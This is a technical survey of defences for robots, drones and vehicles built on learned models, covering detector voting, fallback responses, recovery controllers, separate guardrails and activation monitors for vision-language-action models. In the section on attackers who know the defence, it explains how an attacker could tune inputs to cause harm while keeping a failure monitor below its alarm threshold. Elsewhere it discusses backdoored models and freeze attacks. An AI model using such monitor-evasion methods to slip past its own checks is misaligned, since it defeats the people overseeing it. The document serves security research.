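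### Requiring two checks to agree

The vehicle could be set to stop only when at least two of its three checks raise an alarm at the same moment. If their errors are independent, the chance of a needless stop falls to about 3 in 10 billion each time the checks run. That is one needless stop in more than 10 years of continuous driving, compared with one an hour.

Even a small amount of shared error spoils this result. If 1% of each check's false alarms came from a cause that sets off all three, such as heavy rain, the vehicle would stop needlessly about once every 12 days of continuous driving. That is still much better than once an hour, but far more frequent than once every 10 years.

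How much detection is lost by requiring two of the three checks to agree depends on which checks can detect the attack. If each has an independent 90% chance of detecting it, at least one will do so 99.9% of the time and at least two 97.2% of the time, so requiring agreement lowers detection only slightly. But if false satellite signals affect only one of the checks, the vehicle never responds to them. Even when two checks can detect an attack, the vehicle has to wait for the slower one before responding.

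*When Weak Reports Matter* describes a similar trade-off in using several receivers to detect drones. Requiring support from one more receiver reduced false detections, but lost much of the benefit of using weak signals. Several receivers could also agree on a drone where there was none, when a signal bounced off the same flat surface on its way out and back.

Requiring a vote among detectors makes more sense for a drastic response than for a mild one. For example, the vehicle could slow down after one alarm but stop only after two.

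### Choosing a response

Every response is safe in some circumstances and dangerous in others.

| Response | Example | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with tighter limits | The arm works at a quarter of its usual speed | The limits depend on the reading that the attacker has falsified |
| Slow down | The vehicle brakes gently while it takes more readings | The obstacle is real and very close, or fast traffic is approaching from behind |
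| Stop | The arm halts and keeps its grip | The machine is in the air, in moving traffic or pressing against somebody |
| Replace the suspect reading | A drone estimates its height from its own motor commands | The original reading was true, or the replacement has drifted |
| Hand over to a person | A remote operator steers the vehicle | The person has too little time, or sees the same false data |

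Slowing down is especially useful because it gives the other checks more time. If the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² as soon as anything about the road ahead is uncertain, its time to spare rises from 0.3 seconds to just over 0.5. The half-second check that was too slow at a constant 10 m/s now finishes with a margin of about 15 cm. If the check finds nothing wrong, the vehicle has lost only 1 m/s of speed.

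Stopping is often the best response for a tabletop robot arm, as when ActFovea halts the arm because the video has frozen. But a stationary arm can still hurt someone if it has trapped their fingers or is holding a full kettle over them. It then needs to release the pressure or put the kettle down.

For a road vehicle, the usual aim is a minimal risk condition, which the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A lay-by is an obvious place to stop. A vehicle that stops just beyond a bend on a fast road is also stable and stopped, but another vehicle may well hit it, and one that stops in a tunnel could block an ambulance.

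An attack makes it harder to choose a good place to stop. Pulling over requires data on where the vehicle is, where the lane ends and what is beside the vehicle, and an attacker may have falsified any of it. Braking in a straight line requires far less information but leaves the vehicle in the road. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which readings must still be trustworthy before the vehicle tries to reach the roadside.

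A drone that detects an attack often lands automatically. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) warn in *SpecGuard* that it may land somewhere dangerous or be captured by the attacker. It may also crash. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) tested an autopilot's built-in emergency response against attacks that deprive it of fresh sensor readings. In one case, the response started and landed the drone in every run. In another, it also started, but the drone crashed in every run because its controller could not steady it after the attack. A test therefore has to follow the machine until it is safely at rest, not just confirm that the fallback was triggered.

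A remote operator reacts too slowly to be the first response to a fast danger, so the vehicle has to slow down or stop by itself. The operator can be more useful afterwards, deciding whether the vehicle should continue and by what route. For that, the operator needs the separate sensor readings as well as the combined estimate, which may hide the sensor disagreement that caused the alarm.

### Replacing a false reading

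When stopping is dangerous, the machine may have to continue without the sensor under attack. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) gives an example in which false satellite signals make a drone's altitude reading too high. The drone descends to compensate and would eventually land. The defence detects that the reading doesn't match the drone's commands, replaces it with an altitude predicted from a physical model, and brings the drone back up.

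*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), a survey, points out that an alarm alone does not give a machine enough information to recover. The machine also needs to know which sensor is giving false readings and when they began. Suppose a vehicle's satellite position starts to drift 20 seconds before the alarm. If the vehicle restores a position it saved two seconds before the alarm, that position already contains 18 seconds of drift.

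Ignoring every sensor avoids the need to find the false one, but it can make the machine fly or drive badly. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, showed this by attacking two of a drone's five sensors, the satellite receiver and the accelerometer. They used an existing recovery method that ignores all current readings and works from saved states. During take-off, the drone climbed to 18 m instead of stopping at 10 m. In another attack, during landing, it took about 20 seconds too long and came down 15 m from its destination.

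The recovery system DeLorean tries to replace only the false sensor readings. When a detector raises an alarm, DeLorean looks for unusual errors in each part of the state estimate and works out which sensors could have caused them. It then reconstructs those sensors' readings from saved states and keeps using the other sensors. On four real and two simulated vehicles, it recovered from 93% of attacks on several sensors. The diagnosis is separate from the detector, so a needless recovery usually requires both to be wrong. DeLorean had a quarter as many needless recoveries as the other diagnosis methods it was compared with.

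PID-Piper, an earlier system from the same research group, uses a machine-learned model to calculate motor commands that are less affected by false sensor readings. The model's errors are tolerable when one sensor gives false readings but grow when several do, so Dash and colleagues consider PID-Piper ineffective against attacks on several sensors at once.

### Recovery around obstacles

A drone can stay airborne during recovery and still fly into a building, so SpecGuard trains a recovery controller to obey the rules of the mission. The tests use 12 rules, such as staying at least 5 m from obstacles and remaining inside a permitted area. The controller learns by trial and error in simulation, and its reward depends on how well it satisfies each rule. It therefore learns to steer away before it gets too close to an obstacle, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give it no warning.

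Dash and colleagues tried SpecGuard both as the main controller and as a backup that takes over after an alarm. The backup was quicker to train and brought vehicles back to safety about three times as fast, so they used it for the main comparison. They counted a recovery as successful if the vehicle got within 5 m of the end of its route without crashing or stalling.

| Method | Recovered, obvious attacks | Recovered, stealthy attacks |
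|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| Five earlier methods, including PID-Piper and DeLorean | 37.5–46% | 17–43% |

None of SpecGuard's failed recoveries ended in a collision, whereas at least 81% of each earlier method's did. On a real drone and a real rover, SpecGuard recovered more than 90% of the time and added at most about 15% to the computing load.

The team also tested the effect of false alarms by triggering the backup controller in 500 simulated missions with no attack, and the drone broke none of the mission rules. If that holds in real use, a false alarm would disrupt a mission much less than an emergency landing would, and the designer could use a more sensitive detector.

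DeLorean recovered from 93% of attacks on several sensors in its own tests, but from only about 46% of obvious attacks in the SpecGuard tests, which used attacks on one sensor at a time. DeLorean's own tests assumed no obstacles, while the SpecGuard tests included buildings and other hazards. Collisions made up 81% of DeLorean's failures in the SpecGuard tests, so obstacles probably account for much of the difference. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the vehicle's surroundings.

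The same research group developed all three systems and tested them by inserting false values into the vehicles' software instead of using real sound or radio signals. The 92% figure may therefore not hold against an attacker with a loudspeaker, who might have less control over the reading but disturb several sensors at once. The SpecGuard tests also exclude lidar and radar spoofing, so they don't cover the phantom obstacles that threaten road vehicles.

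Feng and colleagues recommend judging recovery by how long it takes as well as how often it works. SpecGuard's recovery time starts when the detector raises the alarm, so it leaves out the time the attack went unnoticed. To apply the time condition, a designer has to add that time to the recovery time.

*ARMOR* (2025) also trains a drone's controller to cope with false readings. Its drone completed 88% of missions under five types of attack and never crashed. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) studies a stealthier attack that shifts the reported positions of a whole swarm together, so the distances between the drones still look right. In simulation, the reported positions drifted by up to 3.6 m over 400 seconds, but a recovery method that used an independent position reference kept the error near 0.5 m.

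That reference has its own errors, so the recovered position was more accurate than the false one only after the drift exceeded about half a metre. Replacing a reading too early, or because of a false alarm, can make the estimate worse. The vehicle could instead keep the original reading, allow for a larger error in it and slow down until the evidence is stronger.

### Attacks that aim to stop the machine

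A machine that stops whenever it is uncertain is easy for an attacker to stop. Liu and colleagues treat the logic that halts or freezes a robot as a possible direct target. An attacker may only want to disrupt a warehouse, trap a delivery robot or make a car stop in a dangerous place, and doesn't have to steer the machine to do so.

An attacker can also make a VLA stop without triggering any defence. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) made small changes to camera images that caused a VLA to output its signal for ending a motion or doing nothing, whatever the user asked. The attack succeeded 95.4% of the time on OpenVLA, 73.3% on SpatialVLA and 59.8% on π0, an average of 76.2%. Random noise hardly ever had this effect.

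Wang and colleagues point out that a frozen robot can look as if it is on standby or has finished its task, so people may be slow to intervene. The attack can also last longer than one that makes the robot move, because movement often changes the camera's view and weakens the false pattern. A motion filter offers no protection, because staying still breaks none of its limits on speed, force or distance.

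The attack requires full knowledge of the model, which is easy to get for these three models because they are open source. It also requires the ability to alter the model's images. The household arm sends its images over a network, so an attacker who broke the connection's security could alter them. The results come from simulated benchmarks and don't show that a printed pattern in a real kitchen would have the same effect.

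The arm could detect a freeze by monitoring its progress. If it has an unfinished instruction and its joints haven't moved for five seconds, something is probably wrong. Stopping won't help, since the arm has already stopped. It could try another camera or call a person, but running the same VLA on the same image again will probably produce another freeze.

On the road, braking for a false obstacle can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose another car is following 8 m behind the vehicle, both travelling at 10 m/s. The vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes equally hard. The car behind hits the stationary vehicle at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h). If the vehicle had braked at 2 m/s², the same driver could have stopped in time.

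Gentle braking increases the vehicle's stopping distance from 10 m to 25 m. If it starts braking gently and the obstacle is real and 15 m away, it has to brake harder within about half a second. It can use that time to check for a lidar shadow or a matching radar reading, then brake fully if the evidence suggests the obstacle is real or is still unclear when the time runs out. An attacker can still force hard braking with a false obstacle that passes those checks, but that is more difficult than briefly fooling one sensor.

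Attackers can also exploit recovery. An attacker could briefly jam the lidar so that the vehicle discards it and relies more on satellite positioning, then falsify the satellite signals. To limit this risk, the vehicle could drive more slowly whenever it has discarded a sensor, and require stronger evidence before it discards another.

The indirect effects may be worse than any one stop. If an attacker makes a warehouse robot halt 20 times a day, its operators may raise the alarm threshold or turn the check off, exposing the robot to the attack the check was there to prevent. Designers can test for this by letting an attacker trigger every response at will and measuring the resulting harm, including lost work, just as Urbina and colleagues measure the damage from attacks that raise no alarm.

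## How separate the defence should be from the system it protects

A check that finishes in time is still useless if whatever caused the robot's error also makes the check miss it, so the designer has to decide how much the robot and the check should share. A monitor that reads the household arm's camera images, or the internal features of its VLA, is easy to add and has most of the information the VLA has. But one false image or one compromised computer could defeat both. A separate device that only limits the speed of the joints cannot distinguish a cup of coffee from a cup of bleach, but it is less exposed to such failures and much easier to verify.

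### Four kinds of independence

A check can be independent of the main system in its sensors, its models, its computing hardware, and the people and updates that can change it. Having one kind of independence does not guarantee the others.

**Sensors.** Suppose the arm's designer adds a second vision model to look for hands near the gripper. If it uses the same overhead camera as the VLA, an attacker who freezes the video on an empty table hides any hand from both models. A depth sensor with its own connection would give the hand check separate evidence.

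A monitor with its own camera may still use the same vision encoder as the vision-language-action model (VLA) it protects. Li, Yin and colleagues note that most VLAs inherit an encoder trained on large collections of images and text, such as CLIP or SigLIP, with little or no adjustment. Li, Zheng and colleagues warn that a weakness in a shared encoder spreads to the systems built on it. If a patch makes the encoder represent a bottle of bleach as a bottle of water, a second camera that can see the patch may not help. The monitor could still catch the attack if it uses the encoder's features differently, but sharing the encoder makes it more likely that both will fail together.

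**Computing hardware.** An attacker who controls the computer running a monitor can forge the monitor's output instead of having to fool it. If the monitor runs on the same remote computer as the household arm's VLA and sends the arm a risk score, the attacker can attach a low score to every chunk of motions. A check on the arm's own processor would survive that attack. A separate microcontroller in front of the motors could keep working even if the arm's processor were compromised too, as long as that processor can't rewrite the microcontroller's program.

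Running the monitor on a separate chip offers little protection if the same update can change both the monitor and the VLA. Feng and colleagues treat the robot's links to cloud services and update pipelines as channels through which risk can spread. Someone with the manufacturer's signing key could send an update that plants a backdoor in the VLA and raises the monitor's threshold so high that it never sounds an alarm. Both changes would pass the signature check. Requiring a second key, held by a different team, would make this attack harder but slow urgent repairs.

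| Defence on the household arm | Separate sensors? | Separate model? | Separate computer? | Separate updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor reading the VLA's internal features | No | No | Usually not | Usually not |
| Second vision model on the same camera and computer | No | Yes, if its encoder differs | No | Only with its own key |
| Motion filter on the arm's processor, with its own depth camera | Yes, for obstacles | Yes | Separate from the remote VLA only | Only with its own key |
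| Speed limiter in a microcontroller | Only if it has its own joint sensors | Needs no learned model | Yes | Only with its own key or a fixed program |

### When two checks miss the same attack

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% will get past both. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

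The second term equals B's ordinary miss rate only if the misses are independent.

Suppose two checks each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks. If their misses are independent, about 10 attacks get past both. But suppose the checks share a vision encoder and 50 of the attacks fool it, so both checks miss all 50. If each check also independently misses 50 of the remaining 950, about 950 × (50/950)², or 2.6, of those get past both. The total is then about 53, more than five times as many as with independent misses, although each check still catches 90% of attacks when tested alone.

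A third check with the same encoder and the same miss rate would reduce the total only from 53 to about 50. A check that catches only half of all attacks, but whose misses are independent of the other checks' misses, would reduce it to about 26. A designer who already has two good checks may therefore gain more from a weaker one that works differently.

Even the figure of 53 assumes that attacks arrive in the same proportions as in the test. An attacker who finds one that defeats both checks will keep using it. Security then depends on how hard such an attack is to find, and a low joint miss rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of that difficulty.

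Using different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that large models from different sources can fail together because they can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. They call for ways to measure this dependence. A simple start would be to run the same attacks against both checks and report how many get past both.

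### The case for separate guardrails

Kim and colleagues argue that robots built on large models need guardrails outside those models. The guardrail should not share the main model's parameters or training objective, and every plan or command must pass through it before reaching the motors. It should examine outputs that engineers can inspect, such as plans, trajectories and motor commands, and not rely on the model's internal features unless the model is designed to expose them.

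This separation lets engineers test and replace the guardrail without retraining the robot's main model. It also addresses the shortage of training data on catastrophic failures, which recordings of robots at work rarely contain.

Kim and colleagues divide the guardrail into one gate for plans and another for motions, because no single mechanism covers every danger. But if each gate independently applies its strictest rule, the robot may hardly be able to work.

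One example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A plan gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot while it was still holding the pan. In the proposed alternative, the monitor represents the danger as a moving keep-out region, with a clearance of 1 m for the hot pan instead of the 0.3 m used to avoid ordinary collisions. The plan gate lets the robot continue if the motion gate can maintain that distance, and the robot puts the pan down farther away.

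This coordination makes the robot more useful than freezing would, but it makes the gates less independent because they rely on the same information. If the monitor wrongly classifies the pan as cold, the plan gate detects no special danger and the motion gate uses the smaller clearance.

The paper relies on worked examples and contains no experiments. It makes a good case that neither a motion filter nor a language-model judge is enough alone, but it doesn't establish how much separation is enough. *SafeLoop* (2026), which put a wrapper around three VLAs without changing the models, offers some experimental support for adding protection from outside. For OpenVLA-OFT, what it classes as body-level hazards fell from 22.9% to 5.7% of simulated attempts, while task success stayed at about 68%.

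### Safety trained into the model

The opposing view is that the model itself should learn to avoid danger, since it already has the images, the instruction and some knowledge of the task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a robot model to maximise task success while keeping the expected cost of safety violations below a limit:

E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

Here c is 1 when an action breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise, γ gives slightly less weight to later violations, b is the limit, and E is the average over many attempts. Training automatically adjusts the penalty for violations to balance safety against success.

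The robot had to find and pick up objects in simulated homes containing hazards such as fragile ornaments, narrow corners and a knife near the edge of a table. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with FLaRe, which trains only for task success.

| Task | Average cost, FLaRe | Average cost, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.36 | 1.85 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
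| Pick up an object | 7.08 | 0.37 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find an object and pick it up | 43.36 | 8.08 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

The total cost across the three tasks fell by 83.58%. The model also stayed fairly safe on tasks designed to be nearly impossible. Its average cost on them was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things.

A low cost score can be misleading, because a robot that stops early has less time to break anything. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore recommends reading cost together with task completion. Early stopping is unlikely to explain most of SafeVLA's improvement, since its success rates rose slightly. Motion filters can also push a VLA into positions it has never learned to handle, a problem that training avoids.

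The limit applies to an average, and an average of one violation per attempt could mean one minor violation every time or 1,000 violations in one attempt out of 1,000. An attacker would try to recreate the conditions of that one attempt. Hu and colleagues criticise this approach for treating safety as a soft objective, with nothing to enforce a boundary while the robot runs. *ShieldVLA* (2026) makes a similar criticism of training with penalties. It instead trains the model to recover when it nears an unsafe state and otherwise to pursue the task, and reports a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. Because this safety is still learned in training, it provides no separate barrier if the model is compromised.

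What the model learns also depends on the hazards it meets in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple rooms without the special hazards, its cost score for finding an object was 5.01 instead of 1.85. Changing the colours in the test scenes raised its score for picking up an object from 0.37 to 1.82. That was still far below FLaRe's 7.08, but nobody had chosen the colours to cause harm. These results show that training can make ordinary accidents much rarer, but they are weak evidence that it protects against an adversary.

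A designer can use both approaches. A safer model should trigger the external filter less often, and the filter can still enforce a few limits when the model fails.

### Monitors that read the model's activations

One kind of monitor falls between these two positions and needs less compute. It is a small, separately trained network that reads the VLA's activations, the numbers the VLA computes while turning images into motions. *SAFE* (2025) found that when a VLA was failing, its activations tended to fall in the same region even on different tasks, which the paper calls a "failure zone". Its monitor computes a failure score from the VLA's final-layer activations.

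The better version of the monitor had an average ROC-AUC of 78.0 on simulated tasks it had not trained on, so a randomly chosen failed attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one about 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The score is useful for predicting whether the robot will fail, but it is too unreliable to be the only safeguard against injuring someone's hand.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to raise the alarm before a failure happened. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, works once per action chunk:

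1. It averages the VLA's activations separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the results into a list of 6,144 numbers.
2. A small network with a memory of earlier chunks converts the list into a failure score and a prediction of the type of failure, such as a bad grasp.
3. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot can pause or try a correction.

The monitor trains only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure. Otherwise, it might learn to recognise a cup that has already fallen instead of a grasp that is about to slip. The monitor adds 0.12 ms to a 54 ms VLA computation, so its speed is not a concern.

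To set the threshold, the designer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to detect early. The software tests possible thresholds on recorded attempts and accepts one only if it can show with 90% confidence that the threshold meets both targets. If none qualifies, it provides no threshold, which is more useful to a designer than a guarantee that doesn't hold. No threshold qualified in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target, even though the false-alarm targets were loose (15–50%).

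In the runs where the software found a threshold, both targets always held on new attempts at familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of those runs and the early-detection target in 57–90%. The formal guarantee applies only if new attempts resemble the recorded ones, and an attacker has an incentive to make them different.

Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate how often an alarm will be correct. If a share π of attempts fail, the monitor detects at least a share β of failures, and it raises false alarms in at most a share α of successful attempts, then

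P(failure, given an alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

With β = 0.7 and α = 0.2, at least 70% of alarms are correct if the robot fails 40% of the time. If the robot improves and fails only 5% of the time, the guaranteed share falls to about 16%. The same monitor's alarms therefore become less reliable as the robot improves, unless the designer can also reduce false alarms.

An external method can perform better on one kind of hazard and worse on another. In *SafeLoop*'s simulations, object-related hazards occurred in 6.8% of attempts with its wrapper and 10.7% with SAFE plus an automatic stop. Body-level hazards were slightly more common with the wrapper, at 5.2% against 4.7%.

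SAFE and VLA-TuG learn from ordinary failures. A backdoored VLA that places bleach among the drinks may be succeeding at the attacker's task, so its activations might not resemble those of an ordinary failure.

### Attackers who know the defence

A designer should assume that a serious attacker can study the defence. Attackers can buy robots, some VLAs are open source, and former employees know how products work. Such knowledge helped in the attacks on RoboGuard and on detectors based on control invariants.

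*SAFE* and Podolinsky and colleagues evaluate their monitors on ordinary failures, which leaves their resistance to an informed attacker unknown. There is a specific reason for concern. With copies of the VLA and the monitor, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects both the robot's motion and the failure score. They can then search for the change to the image, δ, that solves this problem:

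maximise harm(δ), subject to score(δ) < alarm threshold

A simplified calculation shows that the second condition may constrain an attacker only slightly. Suppose that harm increases as the activations move in one direction, the failure score increases as they move in another, and the angle between these directions is θ. An attacker who can move the activations by a fixed distance can avoid raising the score and still cause sin θ times the maximum harm. At an angle of 60°, that is 87% of the maximum. The monitor stops this attack completely only if the two directions are the same.

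The attack would be harder in a real kitchen than in theory, because real networks are more complex and a printed patch can't produce every pattern of activations. But VLA-TuG's list of 6,144 numbers still leaves the attacker many directions to search. Training the monitor on such attacks would help against those particular ones, but the attacker could then search for others.

Some defences lose less of their effectiveness when an attacker understands them. Someone who has read the PyCRA paper still can't predict the sensor's random pauses, because it keeps choosing new ones. A cap on joint speed doesn't depend on secrecy. An attacker who knows the cap can plan harm below it, but must compromise the limiter or the motor to exceed it. Designers should prefer secrets that the machine can keep replacing over a secret design, which is difficult to replace once it leaks.

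The test suggested for ActFovea, in which the attacker has the code and settings, should therefore cover all of a robot's checks together. Testing each check against its own attacker would miss the shared weaknesses that matter most.

### What an update invalidates

VLAs change often, and how separate the defence is from the model largely determines which earlier evidence still applies to each new version.

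| Defence | What can survive a new VLA | What the designer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | The proof, if the sensors, brakes, motion model and timing have not changed | Timing measurements, and tests of how the VLA behaves after the filter intervenes |
| Written rules for plans | The logic of the rules | Tests that the plan's action names still match the rules |
| Activation monitor | The general method | Collection of new attempts, training and calibration |
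| Safety trained into the VLA | The test scenes and hazard definitions | The safety evaluation, and probably some training |

A braking filter's proof still holds when the main controller is replaced, but the filter may finish too late if the new controller takes more time on a processor they share. A rule about plans can fail simply because an updated planner uses different words. If the planner writes "transfer liquid" instead of "pour", software that searches for "pour" will no longer flag a plan to pour bleach.

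An activation monitor needs the most direct attention when the network changes, because the same activation value may mean something different in the new network. Podolinsky and colleagues trained theirs in 6.8 seconds on one graphics card, and calibration took less than 2 ms for each pair of targets. Collecting the data takes longer. Their dataset has 3,180 labelled attempts across two VLAs, which would take a real arm 53 hours at one minute each, although one product might need far fewer. They also used a Gemini model to label the failures, so the monitor may inherit that model's mistakes.

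If the VLA and a check both change, the designer has to repeat the test of how often they fail together. Updating them on different days lets the old check supervise the new VLA for a while. This would stop one update from changing both at once, though it wouldn't catch every malicious update.

### What the rules require

Rules for vehicles and machines mostly require manufacturers to manage risks and let them choose the defence. UN Regulation 155, which entered into force in January 2021, makes cybersecurity part of the approval of road vehicles. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing cybersecurity, and must assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle. The regulation also calls for measures that detect and prevent cyberattacks. An in-loop defence could be one of them, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a residual test, a sensor cross-check or a fallback controller.

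UN Regulation 155 emphasises defence at the point where messages enter the vehicle's software. For example, it lists forged satellite positioning messages as a threat and requires vehicles to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered. Manufacturers must also tell the approval authority about changes that affect an approved vehicle's cybersecurity. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates.

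ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is an engineering standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. It sets out how to analyse threats, assign responsibilities and manage risks from design to the end of a vehicle's life. It prescribes no particular technology, so it does not require any specific defence inside the loop. A thorough risk analysis might still show that the vehicle needs to check its lidar against another sensor.

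ISO 10218 is closer to the physical machine. Feng and colleagues place it in a tradition of functional safety that deals with random hardware failures and systematic software faults. The 2025 edition covers industrial robots and the installations that use them, so it doesn't apply to the household arm. It adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety, and includes safety functions that act inside the loop, such as limiting force or keeping a minimum distance from people. Engineers usually justify these functions by how rarely their components fail rather than by how well they resist an attacker.

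The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, does cover machines sold to consumers. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from the original text. Where the risks call for it, the regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard. It also requires safety-critical software to be protected, and machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space. Of the requirements in these four documents that address software and attackers, this last one comes closest to demanding a limit inside the loop, though the manufacturer can decide how to enforce it. It is less clear whether it applies to a VLA that learned its behaviour before sale and doesn't change afterwards.
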